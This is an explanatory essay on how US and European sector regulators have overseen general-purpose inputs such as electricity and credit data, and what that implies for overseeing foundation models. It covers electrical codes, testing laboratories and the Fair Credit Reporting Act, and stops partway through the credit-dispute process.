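# How sector regulators have overseen general-purpose inputs, and what it implies for foundation models

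## One input, many regulators

A general-purpose input is a product or service that firms in many industries build into their own work. Electricity is one, and so are foundation models, the large AI models that underlie chatbots and a growing share of business software. Most public oversight, however, is divided among sector regulators, each with powers over one industry or one kind of product. A banking supervisor oversees banks, for example, and a medical device agency decides which devices may go on sale. When every industry buys the same input, each regulator deals with only part of it, and usually none is responsible for the whole.

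### Why regulators follow industries

Regulation is divided by sector partly because legislatures tend to act after trouble in a particular trade. The US Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 in response to concerns about railway rates, and passed its first broad food and drug law in 1906 after scandals over adulterated products. The division is also practical, because officials who spend years on one industry learn how it goes wrong and can influence its firms through the power to grant or refuse licences.

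Congress also spreads power over several agencies for political reasons. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) collects the explanations that scholars offer. Committees want a share for the agencies they oversee. Lawmakers who disagree can settle by giving part of a problem to each side's preferred agency. Some members may want more than one kind of expertise, or may hope that industry will find two agencies harder to capture than one. Some overlaps are accidental. In 2007, decades after Congress wrote the Clean Air Act, the Supreme Court read it to cover greenhouse gases, which gave the environmental agency authority that overlapped with the highway safety agency's fuel-economy rules. Whatever its origin, a division of powers tends to last, because committees, officials and client industries all defend it.

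Some regulators cover many industries. The UK Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law against almost any organisation, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission covers most employers. But each looks for one kind of harm, so its view is partial too.

The British and American governments both want to keep this arrangement for AI. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes a minister who told Parliament in November 2025 that Britain takes a "context-specific approach" to regulating AI. The law firm adds that foundation models, which cross every sector, make each regulator's job harder. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies with expertise in their subjects.

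### From the model developer to the person affected

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) takes its definition of a foundation model from an influential earlier report: a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many different tasks. The paper concedes that breadth is hard to define precisely, so a statute that relied on this definition would leave courts to argue over borderline models. A model developer trains such a model and supplies it to others. It is one kind of shared supplier, a firm that sells a general-purpose input to customers in many sectors. A user firm buys the input and uses it on its own customers, patients or applicants. Often a software vendor stands between the developer and the user firm and builds the model into a product for one trade.

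Suppose that one developer's model reaches a bank, a hospital and a recruiter on the same day. In the United States the chain would look roughly like this:

| Link in the chain | Lending | Medicine | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Company A | Company A | Company A |
| Software vendor | Maker of a loan-assessment tool | Maker of a diagnostic tool | Maker of a CV-screening tool |
| User firm | Bank | Hospital | Recruiter |
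| Person affected | Loan applicant | Patient | Job applicant |
| Where the main regulator steps in | At the bank (banking supervisors) | At the vendor (Food and Drug Administration) | At the recruiter or employer (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission) |

None of the three regulators begins its oversight with the model's developer, a company they do not ordinarily deal with. The developer's staff know how it trained the model, where the model performs badly and when a new version replaced the old one, while the applicant sees only a decision.

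Real supply chains are more complicated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. One entry records ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Counting only supply relationships, 852 organisations are one or two links downstream of OpenAI. In the part of the network that concerns models, the best-connected tenth of companies account for about 85% of the recorded ties. These figures probably overstate how central the developers are, since the search started from 36 model providers and private contracts leave no public trace. Even so, a regulator starting from one hospital or bank would struggle to reconstruct much of this network.

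### Four inputs that came earlier

From the 1880s, private and municipal power companies supplied electricity to the public. In the United States, state utility commissions came to control rates and service, while city inspectors and fire insurers dealt with the wiring inside buildings. Agencies for workplaces, mines and consumer products later wrote electrical rules for their own fields.

Credit bureaus collect records of how people repay their debts and sell the resulting reports to lenders, insurers, landlords and employers. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate the US market. The Federal Trade Commission was long the main federal enforcer against the bureaus, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau joined it in 2011. Bank supervisors and state insurance commissioners encountered the same data when they oversaw the firms that used it.

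Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Governments were the main developers and users of encryption until the 1970s, when IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency and the export-control offices treated encryption as a security matter, while the federal standards bureau treated it as a technical specification. Bank and health regulators came to expect the firms they oversaw to use it.

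Cloud computing is the rental of processing power and storage over the internet. Amazon began selling it on a large scale in 2006, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now the leading Western suppliers. Bank supervisors, health privacy officials and data protection authorities each came across it when the organisations they oversaw moved their records onto the suppliers' machines.

### How oversight fails

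A regulatory gap is a risk that no regulator has both the power and the duty to address. US finance had one before the reforms of 2010. Five federal agencies divided the field, and critics whom Freeman and Rossi cite complained that certain nonbank institutions escaped oversight by all five. Generative AI may be opening another gap. The EU's Digital Services Act governs content that users put on online platforms, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) relays an argument by the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer that the law does not cover posts that a user produces together with the platform's own AI tool.

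Regulators can also impose the same requirement more than once. A European bank or insurer that adopts an AI tool may have to comply with the general data protection law, the AI Act, a law on the financial sector's digital resilience and a cybersecurity directive. Eurofi's *Digital omnibus package* (2026) attributes high compliance costs, especially at smaller firms, to this overlap. Eurofi is a think tank for the financial industry, which has an interest in lighter rules. The law already removes some of the duplication. Banks that meet similar duties under financial law count as complying with certain provisions of the AI Act, as the European Central Bank (2026) notes in an opinion on proposed changes to the Act.

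Contradictory demands are worse, because extra paperwork cannot satisfy them. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, compared the data-security requirements that four federal agencies placed on states. Between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements had parameters that conflicted with another agency's, such as how many failed logins should lock an account. A state can often cope by adopting the strictest number, but the European Central Bank (ECB) describes a case where that would not work. Banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and EU law requires those models to play an essential part in approving credit, which ties them closely to the models that score applicants. A banking supervisor assesses the capital model, while a separate authority may assess the scoring model under the AI Act, probably at a different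 time. The two could give a bank incompatible guidance, and the ECB acknowledges that even good exchange of information would not fix the underlying problem.

The remaining problem, common-cause failure, is hard for any one regulator to see. It happens when many user firms fail at once because they depend on the same input, most obviously during an outage. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) reports a warning from Stanford researchers that foundation models could create "single points of failure" across many tasks. In a survey of the financial sector between October 2025 and January 2026, 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in industry relied on OpenAI, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. These figures measure exposure to a shared failure, not actual failures.

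Firms that rely on the same model can also make the same mistakes, which is harder to detect. Suppose the only three lenders in a market each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about one creditworthy applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model and make identical mistakes, all three will refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who audits lenders one at a time would find nothing unusual. Some of the evidence on how much real models share errors comes from hiring.

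### Many possible regulators

*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the American legal scholar William Buzbee, argues that a problem can go unregulated because several regulators have a claim on it. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from adding an animal while all of them bear the damage. In Buzbee's version the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and officials underuse it. An agency that moves first pays for the research and the lawsuits and has to face opposition from industry, while the benefits spread well beyond its own territory and it may get little of the credit. If it does nothing, voters cannot easily tell whom to blame, since several other bodies could also have acted. One of Buzbee's examples is urban sprawl, which many local, state and federal bodies could act on but none has clear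 responsibility for.

The argument applies rather well to a shared supplier. A banking supervisor that spent two years testing a foundation model would pay the full cost, but much of the benefit would go to hospitals and recruiters.

Freeman and Rossi are less pessimistic about divided authority. They prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", which suggests plain duplication. In such a space, several agencies hold overlapping or adjoining powers over the same activity. They acknowledge that this can lead to turf disputes, inconsistent rules and, at the extreme, inaction. But they also see benefits in better expertise, useful competition between agencies and protection if any one agency fails. For example, if the agency in charge of offshore drilling neglects safety, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still catch the problem.

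They also don't think that merging agencies would solve the problem. In their view, a merger can turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute within one. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed more than forty agencies after 2001, and disputes over who handles drug trafficking persisted. They would rather improve coordination through tools such as mandatory consultation and joint rules.

Overlapping oversight can protect people when the agencies examine the same thing, as in the Coast Guard example, where two bodies inspect one rig. Some uses of AI will produce that kind of overlap. Ashurst, a law firm, imagines an AI payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could concern the UK's financial, data protection, communications and competition regulators at once. Those four already work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Digital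 Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises a March 2026 paper in which the forum identifies where their remits overlap.

Regulators of a general-purpose input more often have adjoining powers. Freeman and Rossi's nearest case is American food safety, in which fifteen federal agencies play some part. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, and the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat and poultry. GAO concluded in 2008 that oversight was inconsistent and coordination ineffective. Bank, hospital and employment regulators are in a similar position with a foundation model. Each examines different user firms, so having three regulators does not mean three inspections of the model developer. Buzbee's prediction seems stronger in this case, unless a law requires someone to examine the developer.

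### Yardsticks

Four questions allow a comparison between what regulators did about the older inputs and what they are doing about foundation models.

- **Can anyone see the input whole?** No single body has to regulate every use. But somebody must be able to gather reports of faults from different sectors and notice that they have one source. Secrecy law can prevent this even between neighbours: in March 2026 the European Central Bank was asking for an explicit legal basis to pass what it learned about banks' AI systems to the authorities that enforce the AI Act.
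- **Can anyone compel the supplier?** This means power to make the supplier disclose information, repair a fault or admit inspectors. Where rules bind only the user firm, it has to obtain these things by contract. A large bank may manage that; a small clinic probably will not.
- **Do sector-specific requirements survive?** A wrong answer does different damage on a hospital ward and in a loan office. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare AI to a knife, one tool whose many uses fall under many rules, and doubt that any single regulatory body will be enough.
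- **Does oversight keep pace with change?** Wiring can stay in a wall for decades, whereas a model developer can replace the model behind an unchanged product name overnight. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators who aim at the general-purpose model itself have little to hold on to except its technical properties, and recommends that they regulate applications and their effects instead. Technical properties also date quickly, so a rule written around them needs somebody with the authority to revise it.

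## Electrical safety: shared codes, test laboratories and inspectors

Fire insurers wrote the first common rules for electricity in the United States. A company that insured mills, theatres and houses paid for electrical fires in all of them, while an official in charge of one trade would have seen only the losses in that trade. In October 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published the document that today's code descends from, according to *NEC* (1999), a reprint of a short history from 1950.

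Insurers also needed someone to find out which products were dangerous. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. *Our History*, published by UL Research Institutes, the organisation that grew out of Merrill's work, describes a fair without a major electrical fire. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the city's fire insurers turned to Merrill because fires kept breaking out in the jute that covered the Palace of Electricity. Both accounts could be true if the fires were small. According to Brady's *129 Years*, Merrill then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

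The National Electrical Code, written jointly by insurance, electrical and architectural bodies, followed in 1897. Its drafters sent the text to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. An insurers' association sponsored the code until 1911, when the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body, took over. Merrill became NFPA's president that year, and four presidents of UL have chaired the code committee. NFPA revises the code every three years and released the 2026 edition in August 2025.

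Most of the code concerns installation. For example, a thin wire overheats if it carries too much current, so the code limits the size of the circuit breaker for each size of wire. An ordinary circuit with 14-gauge copper wire can have a breaker of no more than 15 amps. This limit is the same whatever kind of business uses the circuit.

### From private code to law

NFPA cannot make anyone follow its code. State and local governments make it binding through incorporation by reference, which gives a privately written standard legal force by naming it in a law or rule. This spares each government from writing hundreds of pages of technical rules, but it also ties the law to a particular edition. A rule from the Arkansas Department of Labor and Licensing excludes any later amendments or editions of the standards it names, so the state has to act again each time it wants a newer one. Federal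 agencies face the same limit. In 2016, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, required hospitals to meet the 2012 edition of NFPA's separate code for health care facilities.

The restriction is inconvenient but sensible, because a legislature that adopted all future editions in advance would let a private association change the law without review by any public body. In Minnesota, for example, the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2025) had a committee review the 2026 edition's significant changes in public meetings, and the state put the edition into force the following August.

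Private decisions give the code force even where no law requires it. The U.S. Supreme Court described how this works in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a case about a rigged vote on the code. Laboratories normally refuse to list a product that does not meet the code, many insurers refuse to cover buildings that do not conform to it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors will not use a product outside it. Manufacturers therefore face much the same requirement from several private parties as well as from the state.

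A manufacturer submits samples to a test laboratory, which tests them against a published standard. If they pass, the laboratory lists the product and lets the manufacturer apply the laboratory's mark. By 1998 UL had written more than 600 standards, and manufacturers put over 14 billion UL marks on new products that year.

The laboratory's mark matters most to the inspector on site. An inspector typically visits while the walls are still open, and again before the building goes into use, and compares the wiring with the edition of the code in force. The inspector can't cut open a circuit breaker to find out whether it will trip, so they look for the mark and rely on tests that someone else did, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

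### How the workplace regulator checks the laboratories

That reliance makes sense only if the laboratories are competent and honest. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, lets employers use certain equipment only if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" has tested or approved it. OSHA examines the laboratories rather than testing the equipment itself. *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, the federal rule published online in the eCFR, sets out the conditions.

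A laboratory must have the staff, equipment and written procedures for each kind of product it wants to test. It must inspect factory production to confirm that products still meet the standard, and make field inspections to check that firms use its mark properly. It must also be completely independent of the employers who have to use tested equipment and of the firms that make or sell it.

OSHA staff review the application and, where necessary, visit the site. They then recommend approval or tell the applicant which requirements it has failed to meet. The head of the agency publishes a preliminary finding, and the public has at least 30 days to comment before the final decision. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the products and sites that OSHA names. Applicants and laboratories pay fees that reflect the full cost of the reviews and audits, so OSHA does not have to fund the scheme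 from elsewhere in its budget.

In late 2024 there were 21 recognised laboratories, and OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024) estimates 48 audits a year. About three organisations a year apply for the first time, and the agency usually rejects two of them before a site visit. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) describes a site where OSHA staff found failures to conform in 2025, which the company has since corrected. No member of the public commented on that application, so the scrutiny came from the agency's own staff. Even UL has to apply to OSHA before it widens its scope, as it did in an application that OSHA published in February 2026.

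OSHA controls the test standards as well as the laboratories, though lightly. A standard must either come from a process that considers the views of industry, experts, users, consumers and governments, or carry a safety designation from one of two national standards bodies. A laboratory that revises a standard it uses must certify that the new version is at least as effective as the old one. If OSHA disagrees, it withdraws that part of the laboratory's recognition, and the laboratory must tell the affected manufacturers.

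The weak point is that UL's income comes from clients' testing fees, and a manufacturer with 21 laboratories to choose from may prefer a lenient one. Factory inspections and OSHA's audits are the main protection against this. They work partly because a circuit breaker has a fixed design, which an inspector can compare with the sample that passed. US authorities later used private laboratories similarly to validate encryption products, whose software can change after the test.

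### What a hospital adds: an infusion pump

Hospitals need more than the common rules because their patients may be unconscious and may have tubes or wires inside their bodies. Article 517 of the code, on health care facilities, therefore adds requirements to the general wiring rules. In patient care areas, for instance, sockets must have two independent paths to earth, usually a metal conduit and a separate copper wire inside it, so that if one fails, the other still carries stray current away. Article 517 also covers backup power, but grid regulators oversee the reliability of the supply itself.

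Medical electrical equipment follows a separate family of standards, IEC 60601, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body whose members are national committees. The general standard, IEC 60601-1, covers all such equipment. Particular standards add requirements for specific types of device, such as defibrillators or surgical equipment that cuts with high-frequency current. Where the two conflict, the particular standard prevails. IEC 60601-2-24 covers infusion pumps, the bedside machines that push drugs through a tube into a patient's vein.

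Any device on mains power leaks a little current, even with perfect insulation, because two conductors close together act as a small capacitor, which passes alternating current. The leakage current is I = 2πfCV, where f is the frequency of the supply, C the capacitance and V the voltage. On an American 120-volt, 60-hertz supply, a capacitance of 220 picofarads, roughly that of two metres of ordinary cable, passes about 10 microamps (millionths of an amp).

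Nobody would notice 10 microamps on the skin. Inside the heart, however, a current too small to feel can disturb the rhythm. A drug line can provide the route, since salt solution conducts electricity and the tube may end in a large vein close to the heart. IEC 60601-1 therefore sorts the parts that touch the patient into types, and reserves the strictest limits for type CF, the type suitable for direct connection to the heart. Many infusion pumps carry that rating. The limits for alternating current are these:

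| Path of the stray current | Normal use | With one fault |
|---|---|---|
| From the casing through a person who touches it | 100 microamps | 500 microamps |
| Through the patient, types B and BF (not for direct connection to the heart) | 100 microamps | 500 microamps |
| Through the patient, type CF | 10 microamps | 50 microamps |

The "one fault" column covers the more demanding test. A tester breaks the earth wire in the pump's power cord, so that current that would have run harmlessly to earth must take another path, and measures how much reaches the casing and the patient line. Article 517 gives the socket a second path to earth, but the pump must be designed to be safe without either.

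The common protections alone would not be enough here. The ground-fault interrupter in an American bathroom cuts the power when about 5 milliamps escape from a circuit, which is 100 times the limit for a type CF pump with a fault. It protects a healthy adult well from a shock across the skin, but it would not trip at a current that could stop a patient's heart through a catheter.

A pump can also pass every electrical test and still deliver the wrong dose. IEC 60601-2-24 addresses this with tests of how accurately the pump keeps its flow rate, whether it raises an alarm when the line is blocked, and how much drug rushes into the patient when the blockage clears. The Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the pump may go on sale, recognises the general standard, so a manufacturer can declare that the pump conforms instead of arguing each point of electrical safety afresh. After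 the sale, the hospital's engineers keep testing its pumps.

By the time the pump reaches a bedside, a building inspector, a laboratory, a device regulator and a hospital department have each examined a different part of the chain. None of them has to understand all of it, so the inspector can ignore pharmacology and the device reviewer can assume a socket of known quality. They can divide the work because agreed numbers apply where their responsibilities meet, such as a voltage, a breaker rating and a current limit in microamps.

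### How much safety did the system produce?

The best evidence concerns hair dryers. A handheld dryer contains bare, live heating coils, so a dryer that fell into a bath could kill the person in the water. According to the CPSC (the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator of household goods), UL's standard required a polarised plug from May 1985 and protection against immersion with the switch off from October 1987. The commission's staff then studied how small children behave and pressed UL to require protection with the switch on as well, which UL did from January 1991. A circuit interrupter in a block-shaped plug provides this protection.

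*Substantial Product Hazard List* (Pollitzer, 2011), a staff package for the commissioners, counts 91 deaths reported to the agency from 1984 to 1990, 12 from 1991 to 1997, and one from 1998 to 2004. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) estimated how much of this decline the standard caused. It used an interrupted time series, which compares a trend before and after a dated change, for 1980 to 2007. The regression adjusted for the number of dryers in use and the number of homes with ground-fault interrupters, which would have prevented some deaths anyway. The estimated effect was a 96.6% fall in the death rate (95% confidence interval 90.8% to 98.8%), or about 280 deaths prevented from 1987 to 2007. That total is plausible, because the 1984 to 1990 average of 13 reported deaths a year would have come to 273 over those 21 years.

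The design has no comparison group, so something else could have made bathrooms safer at the same time. As a rough check, the rate of electrocutions from all consumer products in the United States fell by 45% between 1987 and 1997, far less than the 87% fall in reported hair dryer deaths between the two seven-year periods. The plug also prevents the specific kind of death that declined, so the standard probably deserves most of the credit.

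The standard was voluntary throughout. By 2010, more than 95% of hair dryers on the US market complied with it, and the commission then based its own rule on that success. The law lets the commission treat a product that lacks a visible safety feature as a substantial hazard if a voluntary standard already covers the feature, has reduced injuries and has wide compliance. Inspectors can easily spot the remaining dryers without the protection and can now act against them. CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains that the rule does not require testing or certification, so for dryers sold to the public the laboratories' role still depends on custom and commercial pressure.

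The evidence for the electrical code as a whole is much weaker, because electrical fires in homes have declined more slowly than home fires in general, and deaths from electrical fires much more slowly than deaths from all home fires. The trade magazine Retrofit reports NFPA figures showing 31% fewer electrical fires in homes in 2015–19 than in 1980–84, with 9% fewer deaths, and gives part of the credit to safety devices that the code's requirements support. NFPA's *Home Structure Fires* puts home fires of every kind at 3.2 per thousand people in 1980 and 1.1 in 2018. Since the population grew by about 44%, the number of fires roughly halved. The same calculation shows that deaths in home fires also fell by nearly half.

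This means that the falling trend doesn't prove the code worked. It doesn't prove the code was useless either, because households own far more electrical equipment than they did in 1980 and the fires might otherwise have multiplied. NFPA's *Home Electrical Fires* (2019) also records a quick early drop, from 75,000 such fires in 1980 to 66,500 in 1982. The code mainly governs new wiring and alterations, so it could hardly have eliminated a ninth of the fires in existing houses in two years.

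The number of home electrical fires has been flat in recent years. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Electrical Malfunction Fire Trends*, which uses a narrower count, reports 23,700 such fires in 2023. The trend from 2014 to 2023 was a 2% rise in fires and a 19% fall in deaths. Over those years more homes acquired arc-fault breakers, which cut the power when they detect the erratic current of a damaged or loose wire. *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, by Lee, Trotta and King, described these breakers when the 1999 edition of the code first required them. Wiring then caused over 40,000 home fires a year. The Electrical Safety Foundation (ESFI), a campaign group, repeats a government projection that the breakers could prevent half of electrical fires. ESFI also surveyed contractors about service calls, which can show whether the breakers find damaged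 wiring but not how many fires they prevent.

States adopt new editions in different years, so a much better test would be to compare fires in newly built homes between states that adopted a requirement early and those that adopted it late. None of these trend figures includes that comparison.

### Late adoption and thin inspection

The variation between states is wide. The *NEC Adoption List*, which a trade training site maintains, gives the following position in early December 2026:

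| Edition of the code | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 (Washington from 31 December) |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2017 | 1 (Tennessee) |
| 2008 | 1 (Indiana, for commercial buildings) |
| No statewide edition | 6 |

Other trackers count slightly differently, partly because many states amend the code or apply it only to some buildings. Massachusetts had the 2026 edition in force within eight months of its release. Commercial buildings in Indiana follow an edition six behind the latest. Arizona, Mississippi, Missouri and Nevada leave the choice to local governments, so neighbouring cities can follow different rules.

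Some states also fall behind and then catch up quickly. The State of Oklahoma's *National Electrical Code Adoptions* shows the state on the 2014 edition until September 2021, after which it adopted the 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions within two years. The 2020 edition was already out when it adopted the 2017 one. Morris (2026), in *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*, reports that Wisconsin went straight from the 2017 edition to the 2023 one this September, gaining rules on whole-house surge protection.

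NFPA's policy institute criticised this pattern in a 2018 report, which found that about a third of states skip at least one edition and that others delete requirements when they adopt one (Atkinson, 2018). Building Design+Construction adds that arguments over compliance costs often dominate the decision, and that Kentucky's legislature had recently loosened parts of the code. States with a dedicated electrical board adopt new editions in about half the time other states take, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Warns Some States Falling Behind on Electrical Safety* (2018). NFPA publishes and sells the code, so it benefits when states buy the latest edition, and its report links slow adoption to fires without measuring the effect. The finding about boards is more useful because a standing body with a duty to review each edition seems to shorten the wait. However, states that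 care more about electrical safety may also be more likely to set up boards.

People can be protected even where a state adopts a new code edition late, because manufacturers sell nationally and may build to the newest standard. The hair dryer plug reached nearly every home without any state adopting it. Requirements for wiring inside walls don't spread this way, because local contractors do the work and have little reason to exceed the edition in force.

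Inspection is uneven too. Around 2019, three inspectors covered all of Alaska outside Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau, according to *Adoption of the National Electrical Code by State or Local Jurisdiction*, a survey by the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA. Alaska was among the earlier adopters of the 2017 edition, but with so few inspectors, early adoption can't have made much difference in remote villages. Better-staffed states also have backlogs. Minnesota's electrical board discussed its own in January 2026 and aimed to halve the number of waiting permits that year.

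### The packed vote

A code that applies to every building also gives companies a way to attack their rivals. In the 1970s almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls, was steel. Indian Head, a manufacturer, wanted to sell a plastic version that was cheaper to install, easier to bend and less prone to short circuits. Its application to NFPA in September 1978 included a UL fact-finding report, according to the appeals court in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. The expert panel first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further evidence and field demonstrations. The proposal then needed only the approval of the members present at NFPA's annual meeting in 1980.

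Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests and planned to pack the meeting with new NFPA members who would vote against the proposal. Together they recruited 230 people. Allied alone signed up 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The group paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by more than two to one.

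Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples, for profits lost because exclusion from the code hurt the product in the market, but nothing for the harm that followed when governments adopted the code.

Allied relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Noerr*, which protects companies that lobby the government together, even when they aim to hurt a competitor. Allied argued that states adopt the code almost automatically and lack the expertise to second-guess it, so influencing NFPA was the most effective way to influence legislation. The Supreme Court saw some force in this argument but rejected it by seven votes to two. It reasoned that NFPA had no official authority, that its voters included people with money at stake,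 and that a vote to exclude plastic conduit was in part an agreement among buyers and sellers not to trade in it. It also held that following the association's rules was no defence if those rules failed to prevent bias.

Justice White, in dissent, objected that people who took part in writing codes would now risk antitrust liability. The majority replied that its ruling covered only interested parties who exercise decision-making power, and that anyone remained free to argue from accurate evidence. The distinction matters because the steel companies had a scientific basis for fearing that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings, and the jury found that Allied acted partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

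NFPA's current rules make a repeat harder. Members must have belonged for 180 days before they can vote at the annual technical meeting, and no single interest may hold more than a third of the voting seats on a committee. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, sets the same one-third limit for safety standards. These rules protect against a sudden influx from one industry. They do less to limit the influence companies gain by paying staff to sit on committees for years, which consumers and small firms can rarely afford to do.

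Antitrust law does not fill that gap. It gives a remedy to excluded competitors that can afford to sue, as Indian Head could. A family whose house burns because a committee made a rule too weak has no comparable claim against the members who voted for it. In Indian Head's case, the Supreme Court also noted that Allied could have joined the rest of the steel industry in lobbying state and local governments directly against plastic conduit, with full antitrust immunity.

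## Credit bureaus: one law for suppliers, sources and users of data

A lender who sees an unpaid debt on an applicant's credit report can't check the entry the way an electrical inspector can check a wall socket against the code. An employer or landlord who buys a report on the same person has the same problem. If the entry is wrong, the mistake often started at a company that none of the three deals with.

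Congress addressed this problem in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The act attaches duties to a kind of information and binds whoever handles it in any industry, rather than leaving banking regulators to write rules for reports used in lending and insurance regulators to write others for insurance. The duties fall on the credit bureaus that compile the information and the user firms that buy it. Since amendments in 1996, they have also fallen on furnishers, the companies that send information to the bureaus, such as banks, card issuers and debt collectors.

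### What the Act covers

Two definitions determine who has these duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reproduces them with the rest of the amended text in its *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018).

A consumer report is any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that meets two conditions. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. It must also be used, expected to be used or collected, at least partly, to help decide whether the person is eligible for household credit or insurance, a job, or another purpose the Act allows.

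A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply consumer reports to third parties, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative. The three national credit bureaus are the largest examples, but companies that screen tenants or check job applicants' backgrounds also qualify.

Neither definition mentions an industry or a technology. Almost any fact about a person could fall under "mode of living", so whether the Act applies depends mostly on how the information is expected to be used. The Act covers an old address in a report sold to screen tenants, but not the same address in a phone directory. In 2012 Spokeo, a website that compiled personal profiles from public sources, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed the profiles to recruiters without complying with the Act. Because the definitions are so broad, job applicants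 have also been able to invoke the 1970 law against AI hiring tools.

The Act's definition of a consumer report excludes a firm's account of its own dealings with a customer. A shop that tells another shop about a customer's unpaid bill has not issued a consumer report, even if the bill is a mistake.

A bureau may supply reports only for the "permissible purposes" listed in the Act. These include lending, employment, insurance, some government licences and benefits, and a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer started, which is how landlords qualify. Buyers must identify themselves, certify their purpose and promise to use the report for nothing else, and the bureau must make a reasonable effort to verify new buyers. A company that buys reports to resell them must tell the bureau who the final user is and why that user wants the report, so the bureau can know where its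 data goes even when it passes through a reseller.

Some requirements apply only to certain uses. An employer must tell a job applicant that it may obtain a report, using a document that contains nothing else, and must get the applicant's written permission. It must also certify that it won't use the report in breach of equal employment law. Bureaus generally need a person's specific written consent before giving medical information to an employer or lender.

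The general duty of accuracy is looser. A bureau preparing a report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If it does so and the report is still false, it has not breached this duty. Perfect accuracy would be an unrealistic requirement for companies that hold files on more than 200 million people and receive data from about 10,000 furnishers.

Furnishers may not report information that they know, or have good reason to believe, is inaccurate. If they later discover a mistake, they must correct it with the bureaus.

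### One false debt, three decisions

Suppose a debt collector buys an unpaid $1,800 store-card account and attaches it to the wrong Maria Lopez. The collector reports the debt to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Over the next month a bank refuses Lopez a car loan, a warehouse that has offered her a job begins to have doubts, and a landlord asks for twice the usual deposit. Each of them has bought a report with the same false entry. The Act entitles her to the following:

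| | Bank | Warehouse | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it buys the report | No separate notice | Written notice, and a request for her permission | No separate notice |
| Before it acts against her | Nothing | A copy of the report and a summary of her rights | Nothing |
| After it acts against her | Adverse action notice | Adverse action notice | Adverse action notice |
| If she asks the bureau to tell past recipients of a correction | Covers the last six months | Covers the last two years | Covers the last six months |

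An adverse action is a refusal or any other decision against the applicant's interests, so the landlord's demand for an extra deposit counts. The notice must give the name, address and telephone number of the bureau that supplied the report. It must also explain that the bureau did not make the decision, that Lopez has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, and that she can dispute anything in it. If the user firm relied on a credit score, it must disclose the score too.

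Only the warehouse has to warn Lopez before it decides. The warning may be the first time she sees the false debt, and she can object while the job is still open. The Act sets no minimum wait, so how long she gets depends on the warehouse.

Suppose she then disputes the debt with Equifax:

1. Equifax has 30 days to investigate, free of charge. It can take up to 15 more if she sends relevant information during that time.
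2. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute to the collector, with all the relevant information she has sent.
3. The collector must investigate and report back before Equifax's deadline. If it finds that the debt isn't hers, it must also tell the other national bureaus to which it reported the debt.
4. Equifax must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong, and also if nobody can verify it. It then has five business days to send her the result and a revised report.

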